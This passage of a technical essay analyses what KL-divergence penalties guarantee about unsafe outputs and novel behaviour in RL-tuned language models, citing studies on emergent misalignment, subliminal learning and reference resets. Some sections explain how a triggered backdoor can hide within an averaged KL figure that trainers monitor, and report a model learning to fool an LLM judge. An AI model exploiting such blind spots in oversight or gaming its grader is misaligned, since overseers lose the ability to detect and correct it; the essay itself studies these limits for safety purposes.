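$$\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} = \frac{\mu}{a}\cdot\frac{\pi(y\,|\,U)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\,|\,U)}.$$

The same holds for the set $S$ of safe outputs, with $1-\mu$ and $1-a$ in place of $\mu$ and $a$. Taking logs and averaging over the policy's outputs gives

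$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \kappa(\mu) + \mu\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot|U)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|U)\big) + (1-\mu)\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot|S)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|S)\big),$$

where $\kappa(\mu) = \mu\log\frac{\mu}{a} + (1-\mu)\log\frac{1-\mu}{1-a}$ is the earlier cost formula for yes-or-no rewards, with "unsafe" in place of "valid". The other two terms measure how far the policy has rearranged outputs within each group. Neither can be negative, so $\kappa(\mu)$ is at most the total divergence.

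### One in a million

For a budget of $B$ nats, the highest possible unsafe rate is the value of $\mu$ above $a$ where $\kappa(\mu) = B$. If the budget is large enough to make unsafe outputs certain, the highest possible rate is 100 percent. The table gives this rate for three reference models.

| KL budget | Reference rate 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 nats | 0.82% | 0.16% | 0.08% |
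| 0.1 nats | 3.7% | 1.2% | 0.68% |
| 1 nat | 22% | 9.5% | 5.9% |
| 10 nats | 100% | 76% | 52% |

Making the behaviour a thousand times rarer in the reference model helps surprisingly little. At 1 nat, going from one in a million to one in a billion lowers the limit only from 9.5 to 5.9 percent. A slightly looser version of the bound shows why:

$$\mu \;\le\; \frac{B + \log 2}{\log(1/a)}.$$

The reference rate enters only through its logarithm, which is 13.8 for one in a million and 20.7 for one in a billion.

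*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) points out that even a one-in-a-million failure is a serious risk for a model that answers billions of queries. A reference model with that failure rate would fail about a thousand times in a billion queries, and a policy 1 nat away from it could fail 95 million times. Guaranteeing that the rate at most doubles would require a KL budget of about 0.4 millionths of a nat. The budgets of 6 and 10 nats that Ziegler and colleagues set for short continuations allow failure rates of 48 and 76 percent.

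These figures also assume that $a$ is known. A trainer who reads 10,000 outputs and finds nothing unsafe can be 95 percent confident only that the reference rate is below about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a KL divergence of 1 nat allows the tuned model to produce unsafe outputs up to 18 percent of the time. The reference model may also behave well in tests for reasons that do not carry over to deployment, in which case the measured $a$ would not match the rate in deployment.

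### A policy that reaches the bound

A policy can reach this bound exactly. It draws from the reference model's unsafe outputs 9.5 percent of the time and from its safe outputs the rest of the time, keeping the original proportions within each group. Both rearrangement terms in the proof are then zero, so the divergence is exactly $\kappa(0.095)$, or 1 nat. Someone who saw only the safe outputs could not tell this policy from the reference model.

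This policy would also be the optimum of penalised training if the reward were 1 for unsafe outputs and 0 for safe ones, because it is the tilted distribution for that reward. With $\beta = 0.1$, such a reward multiplies the odds of an unsafe output by about 22,000. The probability of a one-in-a-million behaviour rises to 2.2 percent, with a divergence of only 0.19 nats.

Most rewards do not favour unsafe outputs so neatly. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, studied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks whether an answer is right. Let $s$ be the safety of an output and $w = e^{r/\beta}$ the weight that tilting gives it. The change in average safety at the exact optimum is

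$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[s] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[s] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(s, w)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[w]}.$$

This is an equality, although Cho and colleagues state it as an upper bound on the size of the change. If safety and success are statistically independent under the reference model, the covariance is zero and average safety stays the same however far the policy moves. A large divergence can therefore be harmless. But a divergence of 0.1 nats in the wrong direction can make a failure 12,000 times more common. Independence is plausible for arithmetic problems, but much less so for a task where the easiest way to pass the check is to tamper with it.

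For prompts where independence fails, they offer a worst-case bound, the square root of the chi-squared divergence (the average squared change in the probability ratio, taken over the reference model's outputs). This bound is uninformative for rare behaviour. The coin-flip policy above has a chi-squared divergence of about 9,000, which gives a bound of 95 on the change in a probability, although no probability can change by more than 1. The bound is this loose because one step of the proof replaces the average of $s^2$ with its maximum of 1. If $s$ marks unsafe outputs instead of safe ones, that average is $a$, and using $a$ in place of 1 lowers the bound to 9.5 percentage points, which is the exact change for this policy.

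They also tested trained models on five sets of harmful prompts, 1,418 in all, and found that training on mathematics and code maintained or improved safety. This is good evidence about common failures but weak evidence about rare ones, because even a perfect score on 1,418 prompts is compatible with a failure rate of 0.2 percent. Their comparisons varied the training algorithm, model size and task, so they do not isolate the effect of the KL penalty.

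### Impossible outputs stay impossible

Any finite limit on the KL divergence guarantees that the tuned model will never produce an output that the reference model could never produce, because giving such an output any probability makes the divergence infinite.

Language models almost never assign zero probability to an output. At each step, the network computes a score $z_i$ for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by dividing each $e^{z_i}$ by the sum of all the exponentials. An exponential is never zero, so standard models of this kind give positive probability to every possible sequence of tokens, as Dymetman notes. The absolute guarantee therefore would not cover a set of harmful instructions even if its probability under the reference model were $10^{-200}$.

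A trainer can give certain tokens a probability of exactly zero by blocking them during generation. This works with or without a KL penalty, but it prevents only particular strings, and most unsafe behaviour can take many forms.

### An average over prompts

So far the budget has applied to a single prompt, but trainers usually report a divergence averaged over many prompts. An average of 1 nat could mean 10 nats on a tenth of the prompts and none on the rest. On that tenth, a behaviour that had a one-in-a-million probability before tuning can reach a probability of 76 percent.

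The bound still holds for the overall unsafe rate. If we treat each prompt and its response as one combined outcome, the divergence between the combined distributions equals the average divergence across prompts, because both models face the same prompts. An average of 1 nat therefore still limits the unsafe rate across all prompts to 9.5 percent. In the uneven example, the overall rate is 7.6 percent. However, the average doesn't guarantee a low unsafe rate within any particular group of prompts.

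The extreme case resembles a backdoor, in which a policy misbehaves only when a prompt contains a trigger. Suppose the trigger appears in one prompt in a thousand, and the policy then always produces an output that the reference model would give one time in a million. The KL divergence is 13.8 nats on the triggering prompts, but this adds only 0.014 nats to the average over all prompts, which a trainer monitoring that average would probably not notice.

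Penalised training is likely to spread divergence unevenly, because a single $\beta$ lets the policy diverge most where doing so increases reward most. The average KL also covers only the training prompts. *MMLA* (2026), a proposal for systems that keep learning from memory, warns that a KL limit measured during updates does not automatically control unseen histories, tool calls or external side effects.

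### Long runs and repeated rounds

Per-token divergences add up over a response, so a low per-token figure guarantees little about a long response. If the reference model's unsafe rate is one in a million, a total divergence of 13.8 nats allows the policy to be unsafe every time. At 0.01 nats per token, a response reaches that total after about 1,400 tokens. An agent that writes code or operates a computer may generate 100,000 tokens in one run. To guarantee an unsafe rate below 1.2 percent for the whole run, the divergence would have to average no more than a millionth of a nat per token.

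The theorem also applies to such runs. Web pages and programs respond to an action in the same way whichever model took it, so the probabilities of their responses cancel from the log ratio, and the total divergence is still the sum over the agent's own tokens. The bound therefore covers outcomes such as a deleted database as well as text. But longer runs give the reference model more chances to fail, so $a$ tends to rise along with the budget.

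Divergence accumulates even faster across repeated rounds of training if each round uses the latest policy as its reference model. *Noise Space Learning for VLA Adaptation* (2026), a robotics paper, gives an example with bell curves of fixed width. If every round shifts the centre by the same amount in the same direction, the divergence from the original after $K$ rounds is $K^2$ times the divergence of one round, because KL divergence here grows with the square of the distance. Ten rounds of 0.1 nats then total 10 nats, not 1. After one round, the one-in-a-million behaviour could have a probability of at most 1.2 percent, but after ten rounds that limit rises to 76 percent.

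*MMLA* proves a general bound for this situation. If round $i$ has a divergence of at most $\kappa_i$, the probability of any event changes in total by at most

$$\sum_i \sqrt{\kappa_i/2}.$$

For ten rounds of 0.1 nats the sum is 2.2, which exceeds 1 and so rules out nothing. Even for a single round the bound is 0.22, or 22 percent, far above 1.2 percent, because it does not depend on how rare the event was originally. Measuring every round against the original model removes the need to sum over rounds.

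### The first few tokens

The average divergence per token can also be low when the policy has changed a lot at one position. Suppose the reference model agrees to a harmful request once in 1,000 times and otherwise refuses. Its first token determines whether it agrees, and once it has agreed it always gives the harmful answer. If a policy agrees half the time, but after the first token continues with the same probabilities as the reference model, its divergence is 2.76 nats, all from the first token. Over a 500-token response, that averages 0.0055 nats per token, which looks negligible.

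The event bound still holds here, since raising the rate from 0.1 to 50 percent takes exactly 2.76 nats. But judging safety from a per-token average fails, and it would also mislead a trainer who set a small divergence limit for each token but checked only the average.

How often real models behave like this is an empirical question. Cho and colleagues cite several findings that the path of tokens a response follows largely determines whether it succeeds and whether it is safe. Their theory assumes that each path has a fixed probability of success and a fixed probability of being safe. This fits the example, although the findings concern the whole path and not specifically its opening.

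### The penalty against emergent misalignment

The worst-case guarantee is weak, so it is somewhat surprising how well the penalty can work as a safeguard. The best tests of this concern emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it behave badly in general. For instance, a model trained to write insecure code may suggest self-harm in answer to an everyday question.

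Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues compared ways to prevent this while a customer fine-tunes a model in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025). They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 5,400 subtly harmful examples from each of four fields, with and without a KL penalty towards the original model. They then asked the trained models open-ended questions unrelated to the training data, and another language model judged the answers. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers to these general questions and to new questions from the training field.

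| Training data | General, no penalty | General, KL penalty | Same field, no penalty | Same field, KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.01 | 0.38 | 51.60 | 25.69 |
| Legal advice | 25.29 | 2.21 | 22.73 | 8.73 |
| Medical advice | 19.75 | 1.58 | 51.73 | 35.77 |
| Security advice | 26.25 | 2.04 | 16.83 | 6.57 |

The penalty cut general misalignment by 90 to 92 percent and made the answers more coherent. But the penalised models trained on the three kinds of bad advice still gave misaligned answers to the general questions about 20 to 28 times as often as the original model, which did so 0.08 percent of the time. Each figure comes from a single training run.

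The event bound does not explain this success, because it requires the divergence on the policy's own answers to the general questions, and Kaczér and colleagues computed the divergence on the fine-tuning texts. A small divergence on one set of texts does not guarantee a small divergence on another, so the protection depends on how the network generalises. It may also be fragile. Kaczér and colleagues cite work by Soligo and colleagues in which a short period of training without the penalty was enough for the misalignment to spread.

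The penalty also blocked some harmless learning. One test swapped the meanings of arithmetic operators, so that a plus sign might stand for multiplication. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30 to 38 percent accuracy on the three swapped versions. With the penalty, accuracy stayed at 0 or 1 percent, the same as before training. This makes sense because the original model considered the right answers very unlikely, and the penalty does not depend on whether an unlikely answer is dangerous or merely new. But the penalty did not reduce accuracy on questions in Faroese, a language the model barely knew, where accuracy was 44.6 percent with the penalty and 41.6 percent without it. In reinforcement learning on school mathematics, the penalty lowered accuracy from 90.7 to 87.7 percent.

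Mixing in 5 percent of carefully chosen safe examples mostly worked better than the KL penalty. It reduced general misalignment at least as much on all four datasets, and the models could still learn the swapped operators, but their answers were less coherent.

The percentages need some caution because emergent misalignment is sensitive to details of the data. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that differences in response length largely explained why a few good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once. With lengths equalised, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. A defence tested on a single version of a dataset could likewise succeed partly because of an incidental feature of the data.

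A second test uses training data with no visible harm in it. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, told a teacher model to be malicious and had it generate sequences of numbers. A student model trained on the numbers then gave misaligned answers 29.55 percent of the time, compared with none before training. The signal in each sequence is tiny, and for single updates its measured strength correlated at only 0.18 with movement towards the malicious trait. When Liu and colleagues grouped sequences by signal strength and trained for 200 steps on each group, the correlation was 0.85, because small updates in a consistent direction had accumulated.

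The team's remedy penalises movement only along the direction associated with the trait, and only outside a permitted band. It lowered the average misaligned rate to 6.45 percent with almost no loss of accuracy on the number task, whereas a KL penalty strong enough to do as well reduced accuracy by roughly 12 percentage points. Results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 5.3 points, and the method works only for a trait that the trainer has identified in advance. Much of the KL penalty's appeal is that it can be used without identifying the trait, but it restrains useful changes along with harmful ones.

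### Return against bad outputs

The penalty can also hold back improvements in safety. Many reference models already produce some bad outputs, and the ideal penalised policy can still produce them, because tilting never reduces a positive probability to zero. If bad outputs score 10 points lower than the rest, a $\beta$ of 2 divides their odds by about 150, while a $\beta$ of 0.2 divides them by about $5\times 10^{21}$.

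Zhao and colleagues argue from this that any non-zero penalty forces a trade-off between reducing bad outputs and increasing return, which is average reward minus the KL penalty. The ideal policy has the highest return, so any policy with fewer bad outputs must have a lower return.

The argument is correct, but the forced loss is tiny. Let $p$ be the ideal policy's rate of bad outputs, and suppose we filter out every one of them. The filtered policy diverges from the ideal one by $-\log(1-p)$ nats, so by the identity for the penalised objective its return is lower by

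$$-\beta\log(1-p) \approx \beta p.$$

If one output in 1,000 is bad and $\beta = 2$, removing the bad outputs incurs a KL penalty of about 0.002 points, on a scale where rewards typically run from −10 to 10. The penalty is this small because it measures the KL divergence of the tuned model from the reference model, which barely increases when rare behaviour is removed. Any sizeable loss must therefore come from the network or the training, for example because suppressing bad outputs also disturbs good ones.

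One cause is that standard reinforcement learning corrects only the outputs it samples. Zhao and colleagues showed this by having a small model complete "This man is a" with two tokens, which let them calculate the chance of a swear word exactly. Without a KL penalty, standard training lowered that chance quickly at first but little after that, because the policy had almost stopped producing swear words to correct. Adding a penalty with a coefficient of 0.1 or 1 gave essentially the same results.

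Their remedy, RePULSe, trains a second model to find low-scoring outputs, then directly lowers the policy's probability of producing them. They compared it with standard training on models of 135 million and about 1 billion parameters, using 20,000 prompts that mixed harmful and ordinary requests. The penalty coefficient was 0.2 for the smaller model and 2 for the larger. An output counted as bad if its reward fell below a low threshold. RePULSe produced fewer bad outputs at a similar return, although it updated the policy half as often. For the smaller model, this advantage appeared only where bad outputs were already rare.

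The threshold counts only outputs that the reward model scores badly, so it misses harmful outputs that score well. Each result for the larger model is an average over five training runs with 10,000 test outputs per run, which is too few to measure a failure rate near one in a million.

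## How far can new behaviour move under a KL budget?

A KL budget limits how much more probable a policy's outputs can become, on average, than they were under the reference model, but it does not limit how strange a single output can be. A budget of 20 nats is enough to turn an answer that the reference model gives once in 400 million attempts into the only answer the policy gives.

### Three senses of novelty

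An output can be new because its exact string of tokens is unlikely under the reference model, because it is a kind of answer the reference model rarely gives, or because it contains an idea new to the world. KL divergence does not quite measure any of these.

Almost every long string is unlikely. A response with 100 free choices between two equally good words has $2^{100}$ versions, each with a surprisal (minus the log probability) of 69 nats. The reference model routinely produces such strings, and a policy identical to it would too, with a KL divergence of zero, because the divergence depends only on how probabilities have changed.

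To measure kinds of answer, we have to group the strings. Song and Zhu (2026), in *Potential emergence in LLM agents*, grouped a 9-billion-parameter model's responses by the next step the model chose, from 8 possible safety tests in one task and 12 stages of a physics problem in another, and treated these steps as the outcomes instead of the strings. The tilting formula predicted how training would change each step's frequency, with correlations of 0.76 and 0.89 between predicted and measured changes.

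Grouping outputs by kind of answer never increases the KL divergence, so a KL budget on strings also limits how much probability can move between kinds. But changes in wording may use much of the budget. If the reference model is equally likely to use either of two synonyms at each of ten points, a policy that always uses the same one at each point uses 6.9 nats without producing a new kind of answer. That same amount could raise the probability of one kind of answer from one in a thousand to one.

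Whether an idea is new to the world depends on what people already know, which the KL formula doesn't include. A reference model might find a new proof after enough attempts, with no divergence at all, and a policy might diverge by many nats just by learning to recite an old one. AI systems settled several long-open mathematical problems in 2026, but we would need published measurements of their KL divergence to know how far they had moved from their reference models.

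### Surprisal can fall while KL grows

The surprisal of an output under the reference model splits into two parts:

$$-\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) = -\log \pi(y) + \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

Averaging over the policy's outputs gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[-\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big] = H(\pi) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Here $H(\pi)$ is the policy's entropy, a measure of how widely the policy spreads its probability. In the four-response example from the first section, the entropy is 1.28 nats and the divergence is 0.61, so the average surprisal is 1.89, compared with 1.14 for the reference model's own outputs.

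Now suppose the policy always gives response A, which has a reference probability of one half. Its divergence is 0.69 nats, more than in the earlier example. Its entropy is zero, so its average surprisal is also 0.69 nats. The divergence has grown from zero while the outputs have become less surprising, which happens whenever the policy's entropy falls by more than its divergence rises.

Trained models show something similar. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected 16 responses to each of two competition problems from a 7-billion-parameter model, before and after reinforcement learning. They measured the responses' perplexity under the original model, where perplexity is the exponential of the average surprisal per token. The trained model's responses had perplexities in the lower part of the range for the original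 model's own responses. Yue and colleagues concluded that the trained model's reasoning was already present in the original.

The identity shows that low surprisal need not mean a small divergence. An average over tokens can also hide a decisive step. In a 1,000-token response, a single token with a probability of one in a million adds 13.8 nats of surprisal but raises the perplexity by only 1.4 percent. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), a study of one trained model on hard competition problems, places the contribution of reinforcement learning in just such points, a few decisions that the base model would not make. ("Base model" is the usual name in this literature for the model before reinforcement learning, and it is the reference model when there is a penalty.)

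### The average and the extreme

The KL divergence is an average of log ratios, and a few very large ones can fit within a modest average. To see how many, write $\rho = \pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ and let $K$ be the divergence. Outputs that have become less probable have negative log ratios, which offset part of the total. The amount they offset is

$$\sum_{\rho<1} \pi(y)\,(-\log\rho) = \sum_{\rho<1}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,(-\rho\log\rho) \;\le\; \frac1e,$$

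because $-\rho\log\rho$ is never larger than $1/e$, or 0.37. The positive log ratios therefore contribute at most $K + 1/e$. If a share $s$ of the policy's outputs have log ratios above $t$, those outputs alone contribute at least $st$, so

$$s \;\le\; \frac{K + 1/e}{t}.$$

With a divergence of 10 nats, at most 10.4 percent of a policy's outputs can have a log ratio above 100 nats, which means the policy makes them at least $10^{43}$ times as likely as the reference model does. A policy can come very close to this limit. Suppose it samples from the reference model 90 percent of the time and otherwise gives one fixed output whose reference probability is about $4\times10^{-45}$. That output's log ratio is about 100 nats, and the total divergence is about 9.9 nats. With a divergence of 1 nat, the limit is about one output in 73.

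The penalty coefficient $\beta$ limits how much more likely any single output can become, but only at the exact optimum. There, the log ratio of the tilted distribution to the reference model is $r/\beta - \log Z$, which cannot exceed the range of the reward divided by $\beta$. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, no output's log probability rises by more than 10 nats.

### Novelty as search

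If a policy always gives the same answer, and the reference model gives that answer with probability $p$, the policy's KL divergence from the reference is $-\ln p$. This is 6.9 nats for a one-in-a-thousand answer, 13.8 for one in a million and 20.7 for one in a billion. If the policy gives the one-in-a-billion answer only half the time, the divergence can be as low as 9.7 nats.

Training usually runs out of samples long before the KL penalty becomes prohibitive. *ExTra* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) notes that independent sampling takes $1/p$ attempts on average to produce a correct answer of probability $p$. Moving the policy onto that answer requires a KL divergence of $\ln(1/p)$ nats, so an answer a thousand times rarer requires only 6.9 more nats but takes a thousand times as many attempts to find. With $\beta = 0.1$, a one-in-a-billion answer needs a reward advantage of only about 2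 units to justify the move, but a trainer who draws 16 responses at a time would expect to see it once in about 60 million groups.

Until then the reward gives no guidance, because GRPO uses only differences in reward within a group, and there are none if all 16 responses are wrong. Checking intermediate steps can shorten the search. Suppose an answer depends on three consecutive steps, each with a probability of one in a thousand. The search takes about a billion attempts if only the final answer can be checked, but about 3,000 if each step can be checked and kept. The resulting policy is 20.7 nats from the reference model in both cases.

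Hu and colleagues use a version of this idea without a checker for the steps. When every attempt in a group fails, their method restarts from a partial solution that the model wrote with relatively little uncertainty. The overall success rate $p$ is an average over all partial solutions, so at least one of them must lead to success at a rate of $p$ or higher. That one is hard to identify, and uncertainty only weakly predicts later success (the correlation was −0.23). The method also gives a bonus for correct solutions that differ from earlier ones in meaning, not just in wording.

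Combining restarts with the bonus raised a 1.7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 47.1 to 52.0 percent. The share of problems with at least one correct answer in 16 attempts rose from 66.4 to 73.2 percent. Restarts alone lowered that share by 1.2 points, while the bonus alone raised it by 4.2, so restarts seem to help only when the attempts they start from are varied. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a curriculum, which controls the difficulty of the training problems, can also take a model beyond what its base model can do.

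The estimate of $1/p$ attempts assumes that $p$ stays fixed until the model first produces the answer. But success on easier prompts can make the answer to a harder one more probable. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu et al., 2026) compared two checkpoints of the same model, saved at different points before any preference tuning. Both got 3.5 percent of synthetic arithmetic problems right. After the same reinforcement learning, the best run from one reached 8.5 percent and the best run from the other reached 55 percent. A base model's success rate is therefore a poor guide to what training can reach, although it determines exactly how many nats of KL the new behaviour requires.

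### Moving the reference model

The calculations so far assume a fixed reference model. Some trainers replace it during training with a recent copy of the policy, which is called a reference reset. If a round of training reaches the exact optimum, it multiplies each response's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, apart from rescaling. The next round multiplies the result by the same factor again. After $m$ rounds,

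$$\pi_m(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{m r(y)/\beta}.$$

This is the optimum for a single round with coefficient $\beta/m$, as Song and Zhu point out. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point. Each round has a finite penalty, but the number of rounds determines how far the policy finally moves.

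In the earlier yes-or-no example, the original model gives valid outputs 10 percent of the time. With $\beta = 0.455$, someone monitoring the run would see the odds of a valid output multiply by nine each round.

| Round | Valid outputs | KL from that round's reference | KL from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 90% | 0.37 | 1.76 |
| 3 | 98.8% | 0.07 | 2.21 |

The reported divergence shrinks each round and totals 0.95 nats over the three rounds, less than half the true distance from the original model. In this example the distance cannot exceed 2.30 nats, because one in ten of the original model's outputs was valid. If only one in a billion had been valid, the limit would be 20.7 nats. If the reward has no maximum, there may be no limit.

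In practice, training rounds stop short of the optimum. Song and Zhu trained for eight rounds with a KL coefficient of 0.375, which would be equivalent to a single round at 0.047 if each round reached its optimum. The shifts they measured were smaller, equivalent to a single round at about 0.14 in one task and 0.16 in the other.

The best-known use of resets is ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning), introduced by a team at NVIDIA in 2025. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), training against a fixed reference model stalls after a few hundred steps because the accumulated divergence comes to dominate the objective, and resets remove this obstacle. In the companion report *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model in eight successive runs on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction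 following. They reset the reference model when scores on held-out problems stopped improving or fell sharply. Single-attempt scores rose by 14.7 percent on mathematics, 13.9 percent on coding and 54.8 percent on logic puzzles. Part of the gain on puzzles came from better formatting, since the original model often put its answers in the wrong kind of brackets.

The resets may not have worked by loosening the penalty, which was already weak. The team used $\beta = 0.0001$, so 100 nats of divergence reduced the reward by only 0.01 units. The resets also cleared the optimiser's running averages, and the team sometimes changed the data, the reward or the permitted length at the same time.

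Ackermann and colleagues tested the explanation more directly on summaries of Reddit posts. For a 1-billion-parameter model, resets raised the win rate against human-written summaries, as judged by a larger reward model, from 62.2 to 78.1 percent. No fixed value of $\beta$ did as well, although in theory resetting has the same optimum as using a smaller $\beta$. They think resets do better because, late in each round, the policy moves to regions where small changes to the network barely affect the reward, and the reward model is more accurate there. Resets helped three of the four models tested and made almost no difference to the other.

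### Does reinforcement learning find new answers?

Reinforcement learning may only make a model's existing solutions more reliable, or it may also find solutions that were out of reach. Researchers usually test this by sampling repeatedly and measuring pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. A high score at large $k$ means the model can solve many problems, even if it rarely succeeds on any one attempt.

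Yue and colleagues compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. By contrast, a model trained to imitate a stronger model's solutions stayed ahead of its base model at every number of attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that current reinforcement learning does not create fundamentally new reasoning.

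Lucky guesses could have inflated the base models' scores, because wrong reasoning sometimes produces the right answer, so the team read the solutions to the hardest problems by hand. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 school mathematics problems they checked and for five of the six competition problems. These samples are small, but guessing does not seem to explain the result.

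Yue and colleagues left the KL penalty out of their controlled experiments, and the trained model still solved fewer problems at large $k$ as training went on, so the penalty does not explain this decline. When they added a penalty with a coefficient of 0.001, single-attempt accuracy was about the same but pass@128 was considerably lower.

In theory, a trained model should not solve fewer problems than its reference model. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for a yes-or-no reward, the tilted distribution has a pass@k at least as high as the reference model's for every $k$, because tilting never lowers the probability of a correct answer. A trained model that solves fewer problems has left the ideal curve and lost some of the variety among its good answers.

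The ProRL team replied that the pattern appears only in domains where the base model was already well trained, and that longer training can greatly extend reasoning in other domains. Wu and colleagues, who include four of the ProRL authors, then examined ProRL's models question by question, with thousands of attempts on most questions. The base model and the second version of ProRL's model both solved 2,388 of the questions. The second version also solved 48 that the base model never solved, but failed on 175 that the base model did solve. Of the 48, 39 were outside mathematics, which fits the ProRL team's reply, but the second version lost more questions than it gained both in mathematics and outside it.

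Results varied widely by task. On a hard set of graph-colouring puzzles, single-attempt accuracy rose from 12 to 96 percent, but the base model could solve every puzzle when given 2,048 attempts. On another set, with graphs of 20 points, the base model almost never succeeded on the first attempt and needed 4,096 attempts to reach 90 percent, while ProRL solved 88 percent on the first attempt. On a planning task called boxnet, ProRL still solved more after 16,384 attempts, 49 percent compared with the base model's 35 percent.

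Much of this dispute is about distances that are fairly small when measured in nats. If a model fails 8,192 times in a row, we can be 95 percent confident only that its success rate is below 0.037 percent. Raising an answer from that probability to certainty takes 7.9 nats, so "out of reach" in these experiments means more than about 8 nats away. Ziegler and colleagues allowed a larger budget, 10 nats, for cheerful continuations of 24 tokens.

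The sampling method may also exaggerate the limits. At each step, both teams sampled only from the most probable tokens that together hold 95 percent of the probability. A solution that needs a token outside this set can never appear in the test, even though the full model gives it a positive probability and reaching it would take a finite number of nats. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) therefore treats pass@k as one practical measure of a model's reach and does not equate the two.

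Later work mostly finds that the gains are close to what the base model could already do. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got right only after training. The base model solved all of them within 64 attempts, and on average 23.5 percent of its single attempts were correct. Raising an answer's probability from 23.5 to 100 percent takes only 1.4 nats of KL. Longer training did modestly improve reasoning, beyond better formatting.

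*What Broke & Why* describes a similar trade-off in a 14-billion-parameter model, where single-attempt accuracy rose by 2.1 points while pass@64 fell from 66.7 to 63.3 percent. That drop equals one problem in thirty, so it is weak evidence alone, but it is consistent with the larger studies. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, attributes many of the apparent conflicts to how well the base model already suited the task. It also cites evidence that prolonged training can shift from exploiting common solutions to raising the probability of rare, high-reward ones.

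The results so far suggest that training mostly makes a base model more reliable on tasks where it already succeeds often, and that the clearest gains come on tasks where it succeeds very rarely, but often enough to give training something to reward. Most of the evidence comes from models with at most 32 billion parameters, and none of these studies reports how many nats of KL divergence the newly solved problems required.

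### Training without the penalty

Many developers of reasoning models now omit the penalty. Lambert notes that GLM-5 dropped it to speed up improvement, and that the published recipes for the Kimi models from K2 to K3 include neither a penalty nor a reference model. Lambert's own team tried a small penalty when training TMax, a terminal agent. The penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the team left it out of the final version. In long agent runs, the more urgent problem is the mismatch between the policy being updated and the slightly different version that generated the data, and newer methods limit that mismatch instead.

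A model trained without a KL penalty does not always keep drifting from its starting point. Lambert shows one such run, in which a 7-billion-parameter model trained on about a million responses. The reward climbed steadily, while the divergence from the starting model rose and then fluctuated.

Other teams have found that they need the penalty. In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), training easily collapsed without it, and a coefficient of 0.0001 prevented this. *Scaling Up RL* kept the same coefficient because it slowed the loss of entropy. It attributes the disagreement over the penalty to the starting model. A raw pretrained model has to change a lot to reason at length, whereas a model that already reasons well has more existing ability to lose.

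The penalty's effect also depends on how reliable the reward is. Ackermann and colleagues trained small models on school mathematics with and without the penalty. When a program checked the answers, a 0.5-billion-parameter model reached 52.1 percent accuracy without the penalty and 44.2 percent with it. When another language model judged the answers, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 37.5 to 1.9 percent without the penalty, because the model learned to fool the judge. With the penalty, accuracy rose to 55.5 percent.

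### Staying close without a penalty

Reinforcement learning has some tendency to stay near its starting point even when nothing in the objective requires it. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared it with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate a fixed set of examples. Both can learn a new task equally well, but among the many policies that solve the task, reinforcement learning tends to find one with a small KL divergence from the original model, while supervised fine-tuning can end up arbitrarily far away.

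Suppose answers to a task are graded only as correct or incorrect, and 10 percent of a model's answers are correct. Reinforcing correct answers sampled from the model can, ideally, produce full accuracy while keeping those answers in their original proportions, with a KL divergence of 2.3 nats from the original model. Imitating a dataset that always demonstrates one particular correct answer, which the original model gave one time in a million, also produces full accuracy, but the divergence is 13.8 nats.

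The arithmetic of reference resets suggests why sampling from the policy has this effect. Suppose each small update acts like a penalised round with the current policy as its reference model. The tilts then multiply, and the policy follows the same curve as it would if $\beta$ were steadily reduced. At each level of reward, the policy on this curve is the closest to the original. Ordinary gradient steps only approximate this, but they also start from what the policy already produces. Experiments support this explanation. Lambert reports that when Shenfeld and colleagues separated the possible causes, training on the model's own samples accounted for the whole difference, and pushing down wrong answers had no discernible effect.

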